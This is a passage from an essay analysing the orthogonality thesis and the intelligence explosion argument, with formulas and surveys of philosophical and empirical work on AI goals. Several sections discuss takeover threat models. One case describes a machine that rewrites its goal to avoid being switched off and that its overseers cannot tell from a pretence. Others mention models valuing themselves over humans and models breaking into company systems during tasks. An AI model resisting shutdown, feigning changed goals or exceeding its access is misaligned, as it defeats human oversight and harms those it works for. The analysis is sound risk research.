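The exceptions are cases in which a machine serves its goal better by giving it up. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that can read the first one's program and wants to protect ecosystems. It offers to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise, if the first machine adopts its goal. Otherwise it will smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it finds. Accepting would result in more paperclips, so the first machine rewrites its own goal. Some decision theorists recommend a decision rule that would make it refuse, partly because agents that refuse are harder to blackmail. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the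 Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), which Häggström co-wrote, collects other such cases, none of which involves a machine discovering that its goal was silly.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent paperclip maximizer could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips and change its goal for that reason. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would have had a different goal all along, something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim by some standard it already had.

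This answer comes close to making the claim true by definition. If a machine pursues paperclips for ten years and then gives them up after thinking about it, Häggström can always say that paperclips were not its real final goal. He in effect makes stability part of the definition of "final goal", much as Mitchell makes good sense part of the definition of "intelligence". We can't tell from either definition whether a particular machine will change its mind. Häggström later admits that his argument is somewhat circular, since he assumes that such stable final goals are possible.

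His reasoning applies to a machine that compares all its options by a single fixed standard, but less clearly to one whose goals are as muddled as a person's. Müller and Cannon cite the philosopher Olav Vassend's remark that nothing in formal decision theory prevents an agent from updating its utilities instead of its probabilities. The theory contains no account of when an agent should do so. In the online discussion, Müller and Cannon accepted that an agent may need some fixed goal to judge anything at all, and said they had no theory of this.

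People seem to change their final goals. Häggström suspects that they do so because they don't know clearly what they want, and so try one aim after another until something suits them. He compares the single-minded machine to a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as the drive to eat, which they never revise. Hunger strikers do override that drive, although they still feel it. Dung's other suggestion seems safer. He says people and machines may differ here, because training can set a machine's goals without involving the machine's own reasoning.

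### If there are moral truths

All this assumes that a machine has nothing but its own goals to judge by. Häggström concedes that most of his reply would fail if three things were true:

- **Moral realism.** There are objective moral truths, which do not depend on anyone's goals.
- **Knowability.** Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what they are.
- **Motivation.** Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

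He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Realism is not enough by itself. Suppose the true morality consisted of the Ten Commandments. Unless the third condition also held, the Go player could work out that killing everyone would break them and still do it, because it cares about Go.

Philosophers disagree about these claims. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards *internalism*, the view that sincere moral judgements necessarily motivate people, while 45% rejected or leaned against it. Dung adds that moral realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so fewer philosophers may hold both views than these figures suggest. Many internalists think that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine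 might be neither.

Dung argues that even if strong internalism is true, and a real moral judgement includes motivation, that would not make a machine safe. A strong internalist can accept that a professor could write excellent books on ethics and have no inclination to behave well. He only denies that she sincerely judges anything to be wrong. He would have to say the same of a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips.

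Dung's point challenges Häggström's concession. If knowing a moral truth only means being able to state and defend it, intelligence may be enough to acquire that knowledge, but the knowledge may not motivate. If knowing a moral truth includes being moved by it, the knowledge does motivate, but intelligence may not be enough to acquire it. To show that intelligence makes machines moral, one has to show that intelligence leads to moral knowledge and that the same kind of knowledge motivates.

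Müller and Cannon regarded moral insight without motivation as an extra assumption that needs its own defence, and thought that anyone who adopted it would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. Dung thinks this assumption is what the thesis meant all along. This part of the dispute is largely about what to call the position, since on either description a machine could know what is right and do something else.

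Müller and Cannon also considered a possible defence of orthogonality, that any goal is as good as any other. They objected that human extinction would then be a "risk" only in some people's ethics, and that nobody could discuss whose ethics was better. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is highly sceptical of moral realism but says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day. People can also worry about being killed without having a theory of objective value.

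A machine that acted on moral truths might still not protect people. Müller and Cannon think some arguments favour the view that human extinction would be ethically best. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which the true morality requires maximizing pleasure. A machine that acted on it would convert all matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and let the machine have nearly everything else.

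Some possibilities lie between a machine that can keep any goal and one that always arrives at the true morality. At the suggestion of the researcher Stuart Armstrong, Häggström describes a machine's changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals. Reflection might lead to any of a moderate number of stopping points, depending on where the path began. For example, an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist might each think hard about their politics for years, drop many opinions, and still prefer their own country. In the online discussion, Müller and Cannon said they assumed that the results of reflection would not be random. That is reasonable, but reflection could follow strict rules and still lead two machines that start with different goals to different final goals, one of them fatal to people.

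Häggström concludes that people should assign a probability between zero and one to the three conditions all being true. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be zero if they were all true and 10% otherwise. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that they are all true would then put the risk at 7%.

### One dangerous system would be enough

Müller and Cannon have found a real ambiguity, but the argument would still have another gap if everyone used "intelligence" in one sense. Even if a superintelligent machine *could* have any goal, we couldn't infer from that how likely it is to have a bad one.

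The orthogonality thesis also claims more than the risk argument needs. A catastrophe would not require every level of intelligence to be compatible with every goal. It would require one machine that people could actually build, with abilities broad enough to escape control and a goal that is fatal to people. Let *B* mean that somebody builds a machine with such abilities, and *F* that it has a fatal goal and keeps it long enough to act on it. Then, roughly,

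$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(B) \times P(F \mid B)$$

If *B* has a probability of 20%, and one in ten such machines would have a fatal goal and keep it, the risk is 2%, even if the other nine in ten are reflective, wise and kind. The word "intelligence" appears in neither factor, so its meaning cannot change between them.

When Müller and Cannon restated their argument in the online discussion, it still required a machine that can have *any* goals. A reader pointed out that most people who worry about AI think only that it *could* escape human control, whereas the paper's first premise is that it *would*. Müller and Cannon called this an important point and agreed that the argument might then take a different form. They also stressed that they had never denied the risk and were only testing what they took to be the best argument for it.

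The vertical bar in the formula means that the same machines must be able to escape control and have fatal goals. Showing that some machines could escape control and that some, perhaps much weaker, could have fatal goals is therefore not enough. If every machine able to escape control would also revise its goals in a safe direction, the risk would be zero. This is the best use of Müller and Cannon's point about frames, but it turns the point into a claim about which abilities occur together in machines, and that claim needs evidence about how machines work. It also needs a time limit, because revising goals after killing everyone would be too late.

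Reflection on goals would have to accompany the specific abilities that could make a machine dangerous. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly, though they do not count this as superintelligence. Dung thinks it plausible that a machine could overpower humanity without being superintelligent, by being better than people in a few strategically important areas. Such a machine might be extremely good at planning, persuasion and hacking but poor at moral philosophy.

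Dung argues that refuting the orthogonality thesis requires showing that a system needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. Mitchell and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* offer an argument of this kind, claiming that intelligence cannot develop without values. But their evidence comes from humans and other animals, and they have not shown that a machine needs good values to become skilled at persuasion or at breaking into computers.

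Reflective intelligence is also hard to measure. An evaluator can observe whether a machine questions or changes its goals, but needs a standard for judging goals to say whether a change is an improvement. People will disagree, for example, about whether an engineer who becomes a monk shows better judgement than a monk who becomes an engineer.

Researchers could test whether a machine tends to revise its goals, but not whether the revisions are good. Such a tendency could make a machine safer if its developers had accidentally given it the sole goal of making paperclips, and more dangerous if they had succeeded in giving it the goal of helping people flourish.

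## The orthogonality thesis under each definition

Whether a powerful machine could have a fatal goal is a different question from how likely it is to have one, but writers use the name "orthogonality thesis" for answers to both. At least three claims share the name:

1. **Possibility.** More or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal.
2. **Equal difficulty.** A highly intelligent agent with one goal is no harder to make than an equally intelligent agent with another.
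3. **Likelihood.** The highly intelligent systems that people in fact build are likely to have goals unrelated to human ones.

### Who makes which claim

Bostrom's statement of the thesis is only that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He adds in a footnote that it might not be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects people. He also doesn't hold that all goals are equally hard to give an AI, since he thinks it would be easier to create one that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values.

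Armstrong defends the possibility claim at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He concedes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", because it has some odd exceptions. He defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal that is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

One of Armstrong's arguments concerns an oracle, a superintelligent machine that only answers questions about the world. If people could build one, they could connect it to a machine of human-level intelligence whose goal was to make paperclips. That machine could use the oracle to find options it would otherwise overlook and to predict the result of each, then choose the one that produced the most paperclips. The pair would amount to a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips, so anyone who thinks such a superintelligence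 is impossible has to say that oracles are impossible too.

Armstrong argues that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on the final goals of machines that people could build. This could mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or that a machine's intelligence is almost no guide to its probable goals. The oracle argument shows only the first, but that is enough to support his warning to designers that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals.

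Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguishes a weak form, which is the possibility claim, from a strong form, which is close to equal difficulty. Suppose aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. According to the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them, and would need no defect in its reasoning to go on wanting them. The researcher Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, expresses this in terms of *K*, the length of the code that each part needs:

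$$K(\text{agent}) \approx K(\text{intelligence}) + K(\text{goal}) + \text{constant}$$

A machine whose goal was human flourishing might need more code than one whose gowas to make paperclips, but only because flourishing takes longer to describe. Both could use the same planning code.

Yudkowsky points out that the thesis does not concern what engineers will want to build. He reasons that if it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and so a great many chances for one of them to have any given goal. This supports a claim about which minds are possible, not which are likely to be built. Even if very few possible minds would be good for people, it would follow that the first superintelligence will probably be bad for them only if developers picked a design at random. Nearly every page of a cookbook has a recipe, though almost no arrangement of letters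 is one, because the author didn't choose the letters at random.

A paper by David Denkenberger, Anders Sandberg and colleagues about food supplies after a global catastrophe describes the goals of a superintelligence as "essentially arbitrary" and cites Bostrom. Bostrom's paper supports this only if "arbitrary" means that almost any goal is possible.

An argument that machines are likely to pursue goals people don't want needs premises about how developers make them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer one such premise, that there is no simple, cheat-proof score for whether a machine is steering where people want.

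### The possibility claim, definition by definition

How much evidence the possibility claim needs depends on what "intelligence" means.

| Intelligence as | Can a high level go with almost any goal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Yes, almost by construction, if the goal arrives as a reward | The reward can stand for anything measurable, but an agent that ignores it to pursue a goal of its own scores low |
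| Optimization power | Yes, almost by construction | The calculation starts from the agent's own ranking of outcomes and accepts any ranking |
| *g* | Only evidence can tell | *g* summarizes test scores, which leave open what high scorers want |
| Learning efficiency | Only evidence can tell | The formula does not mention goals, but some motives may help a system learn |
| Reflective intelligence | Disputed | Judging goals is part of the ability, and good judgement may or may not lead to particular goals |

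Armstrong supports the possibility claim with AIXI, the agent that scores highest on universal intelligence. People can turn any measurable goal into a reward signal, and AIXI will pursue it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* objects that AIXI's performance depends on the choice of universal computer, which the paper treats as a kind of body. Leike and Hutter's theorems confirm this, but the dependence is on the computer and not on the goal. A computer chosen so that AIXI expects to lose reward by acting would keep it inactive whether its rewards were for paperclips or for kindness.

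Defining intelligence as optimization power doesn't settle whether the orthogonality thesis is true. Yudkowsky says he means the thesis to be true in practice, not because of a sneaky definition. His measure can be applied to a ranking of outcomes with paperclips at the top, but that doesn't show that any real machine could search efficiently for ways to make paperclips, or would keep the same ranking as it learned.

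If intelligence means *g*, researchers would have to collect data on motives separately from test scores to test the orthogonality thesis, and the results might differ between people and language models. High scorers probably share at least one motive, wanting to do well on the test, because someone who sees no point in a test will do badly on it whatever her ability.

If intelligence means learning efficiency, one objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a machine that cared only about paperclips would learn less than a curious one. Yudkowsky replies that it would study electromagnetism as soon as it saw that this would help it make paperclips, and that it could see this at least as well as its critics can. This is convincing for a machine that can already judge which research will be useful, but a newborn baby can't judge that and may need to like novelty for its own sake to start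 learning.

If intelligence means reflective intelligence, whether the orthogonality thesis holds depends on the disputes about moral truth and motivation that divide Häggström from Müller and Cannon. Bostrom avoids these disputes by defining intelligence instrumentally. He discusses a man, imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at planning and therefore highly intelligent by the instrumental definition.

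### Goals that a mind cannot hold or achieve

The orthogonality thesis has exceptions even when intelligence means only skill at finding means to ends. Bostrom's were goals too complicated for a simple mind and an urgent wish to be stupid. Armstrong adds goals that would cripple any agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or one that takes twenty years to look up each time the agent consults it. He also finds it hard to see how an agent that wanted to be stupid could have become intelligent.

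Other goals are impossible to achieve. Yudkowsky's example is making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which nobody could do for any reward. Armstrong still counts impossible goals as goals, and notes that mathematicians have occasionally tried to prove classical logic inconsistent. An agent can therefore have an impossible goal, but no amount of intelligence will let it succeed.

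None of these exceptions weakens the risk argument much. Making paperclips, for example, is simple enough to describe, possible, and easier for a clever agent than for a stupid one.

### Agents with a reason to rewrite their goals

Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal. It might want others to trust its promises, or want to satisfy or frustrate people who care what its goals are. It might have a goal about its own character, such as becoming compassionate. It might also delete part of a goal that takes more resources to store than it is ever likely to be worth.

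*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, which James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy wrote with Häggström, works through a case about promises. A paperclip-making machine of about human intelligence realizes that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to respect their wishes, but they would expect it to break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it rewrites its goal to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. If it expects to make 1,000 paperclips if it keeps its old goal and is switched off, but a million if it changes the goal and survives, then the change clearly makes sense even by the standard of the old goal.

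The change helps only if the machine cares how others treat it and they can observe its goal at least in part. Miller and his co-authors therefore expect different results in different surroundings:

- A machine far more powerful than everyone else has no need to win anyone's trust, and the orthogonality thesis applies in full.
- A machine that faces a few powerful agents will probably modify its goal to some extent.
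- Among many evenly matched machines, where even a slight disadvantage is fatal, each will give up nearly all of its original goal for one that helps it survive.

Their examples count against the claim that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal can exist in any surroundings, but not against the weaker claim that almost any pairing can exist in some surroundings. Whether this helps people depends on when the machine changes its goal. If it sincerely changed its goal while its programmers could still switch it off, it would keep the new goal after it became too powerful for them to do so. But the programmers would have to distinguish a sincere change from a pretence. In the story, even the machine is unsure whether its change is sincere, and it searches itself for hidden code that would restore its old goal.

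### The Obliqueness Thesis

Taylor thinks intelligence changes goals more generally. She calls part of a mind *orthogonal* if it is basically independent of intelligence, and *diagonal* if it approaches a single end point as intelligence grows. In the usual view, values are orthogonal and beliefs are diagonal. Her Obliqueness Thesis is that minds don't divide neatly into these two kinds of parts. They have *oblique* parts, which change as intelligence grows but don't approach a single end point.

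One of her arguments is that more intelligent agents will tend to remove inconsistencies from their preferences. For example, a person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink he started with. Weak agents can't be perfectly consistent, because the calculations are too long for them. Some kinds of preference therefore fit some levels of intelligence better than others, which contradicts equal difficulty. But this restricts the structure of preferences much more than their content, since a perfectly consistent agent can still want paperclips.

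Another argument is that behaviour does not reveal where beliefs end and values begin. One farmer thinks that the chance of drought is one in three, and values a tonne of grain twice as much in a drought as in a normal year. Another thinks that the chance is one in two and values every tonne equally. If *d* and *n* are the harvests that a crop gives in drought and in normal years, they rank crops by

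$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 2d + \tfrac{2}{3}\times n = \tfrac{2}{3}(d+n) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}d + \tfrac{1}{2}n = \tfrac{1}{2}(d+n)$$

Both will always choose the same crop. Taylor infers that if intelligence changes beliefs, it probably changes values too, but she considers this argument weaker than the one about consistency.

Taylor's argument about concepts applies more directly to paperclips. An agent states its goals in terms of what it believes exists, and a more intelligent agent will revise that view. The concept of a paperclip may look unnatural to a mind that describes the world in terms of fundamental physics, and Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to translate an old goal into new concepts. This is a problem for goals that depend on disputed ideas, such as personal identity, but a less serious one for many ordinary goals. For example, chemists still wanted to drink water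 after learning that it is H₂O.

Taylor very roughly guesses that intelligence and values are "3 degrees off", or almost diagonal, but isn't sure what this number measures. The researcher Wei Dai replied that the practical problem remains unless all mature superintelligences end up with the same values. If only some of their possible values are acceptable to people, getting the right ones matters as much as ever.

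### Competition, evolution and relevance

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay from April 2026, argues that machines that improve themselves and compete will tend to end up valuing intelligence itself. The argument is that a machine devoted to paperclips has to keep redefining "paperclip" as its understanding of physics improves, and this extra work puts it at a disadvantage against rivals that directly pursue greater ability. The essay still accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence does not bring human morality.

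This translation probably takes little effort for a machine able to redesign whole industries. A rival whose goal was intelligence would also have to decide what counts as intelligence, which has proved much harder than recognizing a paperclip. The essay concedes that a machine with a stupid goal might win before competition could eliminate it. Even if the essay is right, people would have little reason to feel safer facing machines that pursued ever more intelligence.

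*Orthogonality is Expensive* argues that a system able to do everything equally well would require prohibitive resources, whereas a specialized one can exploit patterns that recur in its work. A general planner completely separate from its goal is therefore one extreme among possible designs, and developers may well choose another. This weakens the claim that all combinations of intelligence and goals are equally easy to build, but doesn't affect the claim that they are all possible.

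In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen argues that intelligence can't work without values. A chess player who has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns faces about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. There are 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways to write a 500-word answer with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. No computer could examine them all. Animals and people manage because their values make them notice what matters and ignore the rest. Heylighen thinks a machine with one fixed goal would lack such a filter and be overwhelmed by possibilities.

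This shows that an intelligent machine needs a way to ignore irrelevant possibilities, but not that it needs human values. Stockfish also avoids examining 10⁸⁸ sequences by estimating which positions are promising, and its only goal is to win. A paperclip maximizer would similarly need a way to judge what matters for making paperclips.

Heylighen argues separately that language models absorb people's values together with their knowledge, because they learn what to say from human writing. If a user asks a model to maximize paperclip production, he says, there is no chance that it will propose feeding human flesh into the factory, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. This is a good reason to expect such models to start out with fairly human goals, and it counts against the likelihood claim. But "no chance" is too strong, because human writing also includes crime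 novels and war plans. Heylighen worries that a model might help a user who is about to lose his job by looking for material to blackmail the boss. Developers also train models further to complete tasks, and in 2026 some models broke into real companies' systems while trying to complete a task.

### Do values change with capability?

Studies of language models allow a more direct check. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 models, 18 of them open-source, which of two outcomes they preferred, and swapped the order to check whether it affected the answer.

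They then gave each outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², chosen to fit the answers as well as possible. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the area under a bell curve to the left of a point. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The better the formula fits, the closer the model comes to having one consistent ranking.

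Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more consistent preferences. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models' answers produced one less than 1% of the time. This fits Taylor's prediction about consistency. Consistent preferences aren't necessarily good, and the researchers found cases in which models valued themselves above humans. The study relied on the models' stated preferences, which may differ from how the models would act.

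*Incoherent Values?* (2026) did not find the same trend. It tested 16 models by changing a quantity in the options step by step and checking whether preferences moved steadily in one direction. A prize that grows from $100 to $1,000 to $10,000, for example, should become more attractive each time. On average, preferences moved in the right direction at every step in only 58.1% of the comparisons. With extended reasoning turned off, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Some much smaller models did about as well as GPT-5.4 did with reasoning turned on.

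The two results conflict less than they seem to, because avoiding cycles among very different outcomes is a less strict test than responding correctly to every small change in a number. In the later study, the answers lay close to a steady trend (an average *R*² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit), so many of the failures must have been slight. Developers also often train small models to imitate large ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

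Two models can be perfectly consistent and still have opposite goals, so consistency is only part of the question. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared the content of models' values with those of people. The most capable models clustered around one extreme profile, at distances of 0.536 to 1.505 from the human average on the study's scale. Less capable models were scattered across three profiles, at distances of 0.410 to 1.146. The most capable models were therefore more like one another than the less capable ones were, but not more like people. However, the two ranges overlap a great deal, and the study attributes the clustering to repeated alignment training as well as to capability.

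*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared three sizes of model in each of three families, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Mistral 2. It found that size had no systematic effect on how readily models endorsed limits on rights.

None of these comparisons can separate the effects of capability from those of training. The most capable models may share values because a few companies train them in similar ways.

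A better test would change a model's values and see whether its abilities suffered. Researchers have done the first part. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations outside its training. In the study of human rights, instructions to adopt a different persona easily shifted the answers of Gemma 3 models of every size. So far, it has not been noticeably harder to change the values of more capable models. But these models are far from the level at which the risk argument applies, and changing a model's survey answers is not the same as changing its final goals.

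### The version that the risk argument needs

The possibility claim is too weak to support the risk argument, because it could be true even if every machine people ever build is kind. The argument does not depend on good and harmful goals being equally hard to build in. If harmful goals were harder, developers might still produce them by accident, and if good goals were harder, as Bostrom suspects, the danger would be greater. The likelihood claim would support the argument, but it is stronger than necessary. It is enough if there is a substantial chance that the machines able to escape control will have a fatal goal and keep it long enough to act on it.

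If reflective intelligence includes good judgement about goals, a machine with a goal fatal to humans doesn't count as intelligent. This makes the orthogonality thesis hard to investigate, because the definition leaves open whether a machine could be highly capable in other ways and still have such a goal.

Defining intelligence as *g* or as learning efficiency leaves open whether it is linked to good values, and such a link would be reassuring only if it also held for the machines that could escape control. Instrumental intelligence suits arguments about AI risk better, provided that researchers specify the skills they mean, such as planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. The claim that a machine with those skills could have almost any goal is then nearly trivial, so it should not count as evidence of danger. Whether such machines tend to have goals that people can live with is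 an empirical question, and the answer may depend on how developers train them.

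## The intelligence explosion argued without "intelligence"

The claim about growth, that intelligent machines can design more intelligent machines, also becomes clearer when we name the skills involved. Good used "intelligence" both for what makes a machine able to design other machines and for what would leave people far behind. Chalmers calls the first *G* and the second *H*. *G* is a capacity that systems can use to create systems with more of it, such as programming ability. *H* is a capacity that people care about, such as the ability to do science, create weapons or take over the world. If *G* can keep increasing in this way, and enough *G* brings *H* with it, both will far exceed the human level, whether or not intelligence is a single measurable thing.

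### The argument step by step

Chalmers gives every system a positive number for each capacity. If *G* is a system's number for one capacity, *G′* ("G prime") is the highest *G* of any system it could create. A programmer who scores 50 and could write a program that scores 55, but no higher, has a *G* of 50 and a *G′* of 55.

One capacity can track another in two ways:

- **Strict tracking.** *G* strictly tracks *H* if a system with more *G* than another also has more *H*, by at least the same proportion. Twice the *G* means at least twice the *H*.
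- **Loose tracking.** *G* loosely tracks *H* if a large enough amount of *G* brings any level of *H*, however high.

In symbols, for systems *a* and *b*:

$$\text{strict: if } G(a) > G(b), \text{ then } \frac{H(a)}{H(b)} \ge \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}$$

$$\text{loose: for every } y \text{ there is an } x \text{ such that if } G(a) > x, \text{ then } H(a) > y$$

*G* is self-amplifying if people can create a system with more *G* than they have, and *G* strictly tracks *G′* in the line of systems that follows. The argument is then:

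1. *G* is self-amplifying.
2. *G* loosely tracks *H* in the systems that follow.
3. Therefore, unless something prevents it, there will be systems whose *G* and *H* far exceed the human level.

To see why the conclusion follows, suppose people have an amount *G*₀ and build a machine with a larger amount, *G*₁. Call the ratio between them *δ*. The machine has *δ* times as much *G* as people, so by strict tracking its *G′* is at least *δ* times theirs. Their *G′* is at least *G*₁, because they built a machine with that much. The machine can therefore build a successor with at least *δ* times *G*₁. The same reasoning applies to the successor, so after *n* generations

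$$G_n \ge \delta^{\,n}\, G_0$$

This eventually passes any number, because *δ* is greater than 1. The second premise then says that *H* will pass any number too.

The things that might prevent it include wars, shortages of energy or money, and a decision by people or machines not to build the next system. Chalmers thought such a decision was the most likely obstacle.

### A hundredfold, or a fifth more

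If each generation has 10% more *G* than the one before, *G* passes 100 times the human level after 49 generations. If a hundredfold rise in *H* required a thousandfold rise in *G*, it would take 73 generations. The growth has to last only that long, so the fact that it must eventually stop is not an objection.

The result is very different if the gains shrink. Chalmers considers gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, each half the one before:

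$$1.1 \times 1.05 \times 1.025 \times 1.0125 \times \cdots \approx 1.21$$

After three generations, *G* is already 18% above its starting point, and it never rises more than about 21% above that point. There is no explosion, even though every machine in this series builds a better one, as Good said it would.

The gains could also shrink more slowly, to a half, a third and then a quarter of the first. *G* would then have no upper limit, but a hundredfold rise would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations. One therefore has to show both that machines can improve on their designers and that the improvements don't shrink too fast.

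Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but doubts that they would prevent an explosion. He points out that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. This shows that a small advantage can have a large effect once, but it is weak evidence that the effect would be as large 48 more times.

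The argument also leaves out how long each generation takes. At a year each, 49 generations take 49 years. If the first takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they take just under ten. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this interval the generation time and shows that growth can become infinite by some date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough, however much each generation gains. Ord thinks this is very unlikely, because some steps, such as training a large model or building new chip-making equipment, will always take a while. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up as machines took over the research, settle at a faster exponential rate, and then level off.

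### The choice of scale

Both premises depend on the numbers assigned to *G*. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for another that ranks every system in the same order.

Suppose people score 100 and each machine scores 10% more than its designer. If we replace every score with its base-10 logarithm, people score 2 and each generation adds about 0.041. The first machine is now only 2% ahead of people, and later percentage gains are even smaller. *G* no longer strictly tracks *G′*, so the first premise is false, although nothing about the machines has changed. A machine with a hundred times the human score arrives after 49 generations on the old scale and after 4,784 on the new one.

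Chalmers replies that the argument should use only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive sense of intelligence. But we are better at intuitively ranking abilities than at judging how much they differ. Most people would agree that a brilliant mathematician is better at mathematics than a competent one, but few would have a view on whether she is 20% better or ten times better.

The statement "intelligence is growing exponentially" is therefore neither true nor false until somebody chooses a scale and justifies the choice. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating for players. Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds.

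Even a rise to infinity may come from the choice of scale. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a chess program whose intelligence, *I*, rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect play. If someone reports 1/(1 − *I*) instead, a program at 0.9 scores 10, one at 0.999 scores 1,000, and the score becomes infinite as play becomes perfect. Ord warns of a similar effect in the "time horizon", a popular measure of the longest task an AI system can complete, in hours of human work. An infinite time horizon would mean only that the system was perfectly reliable at tasks like those in the test.

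Some claims are true on any scale that ranks machines in the same order, such as that each machine is better than the last, or that by a certain year a machine will do a particular thing that no human can. Arguments about risk can often use such claims, because people would lose control to a machine that could do certain things, whatever its score.

### What exactly would explode?

Scores on universal intelligence, the measure Hutter devised with Legg, all lie between 0 and 1, so an explosion seems impossible. Hutter doesn't think this settles the matter, because a tiny difference in score might determine which very advanced machines survive.

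He also separates intelligence from speed. If a computer ran a simulated society and its surroundings a thousand times faster, no individual in it would become more intelligent. The people inside would notice only that the outside world had slowed down, while outside observers would see everything in the simulation speed up until they could no longer follow it.

This distinction matters for the theory of intelligence but much less for anyone competing with the simulated society. Its engineers would do almost three years' work every day. If *H* is the amount of research a group completes in a year, *H* would rise a thousandfold. Chalmers likewise accepts that a limited gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed could together have some of the effects of an explosion.

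Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, narrows down *G* by a different route. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains of interest, but Benthall observes that only skills that help a machine improve itself matter to an explosion. One of them is prediction. A machine could predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting with better assumptions or getting better data. Benthall argues that its own cleverness can't take it far in any of these:

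- No calculation can be more than perfectly accurate.
- The hardware limits the speed.
- A machine can't improve its starting assumptions intelligently without learning from data.
- Data come from the world outside, and the machine can't produce them by thinking.

This is a good argument against an explosion in a system that can't get new chips or data, but it is weaker against one inside a company that constantly acquires both. The limits also don't show how much improvement is possible before reaching them. Weather forecasters can't exceed perfect accuracy either, but they have been getting closer to it for decades.

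Benthall also shows that if improvements become harder to make in proportion to intelligence, growth approaches linear instead of exponential. He concludes that the risk is much lower. But linear growth can also be fast. A machine that gained ten times the human level every year, for example, would reach a hundred times that level within a decade.

### Are good ideas getting harder to find?

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes how fast their intelligence would then grow. At 2% growth a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, it does so in under 18 months. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that a period of fast growth is not enough. For example,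 researchers found in 1960 that world population had been growing so fast that it would become infinite by 2026 if the pattern continued. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He also argues that research gets harder as it goes on, because people find the easy ideas first. A billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving at the same rate between 1971 and 2014, but research on them became eighteen times less productive, and companies had to spend far more on it.

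These figures make diminishing returns very likely. They don't show that an explosion is impossible, because in an explosion the research also produces more researchers. Ord sets out a model from economics in which AI systems do all the research and *A* is their efficiency, meaning how much research they do with a given amount of computing power. If the amount of computing power is fixed,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{\,1+\lambda-\beta}$$

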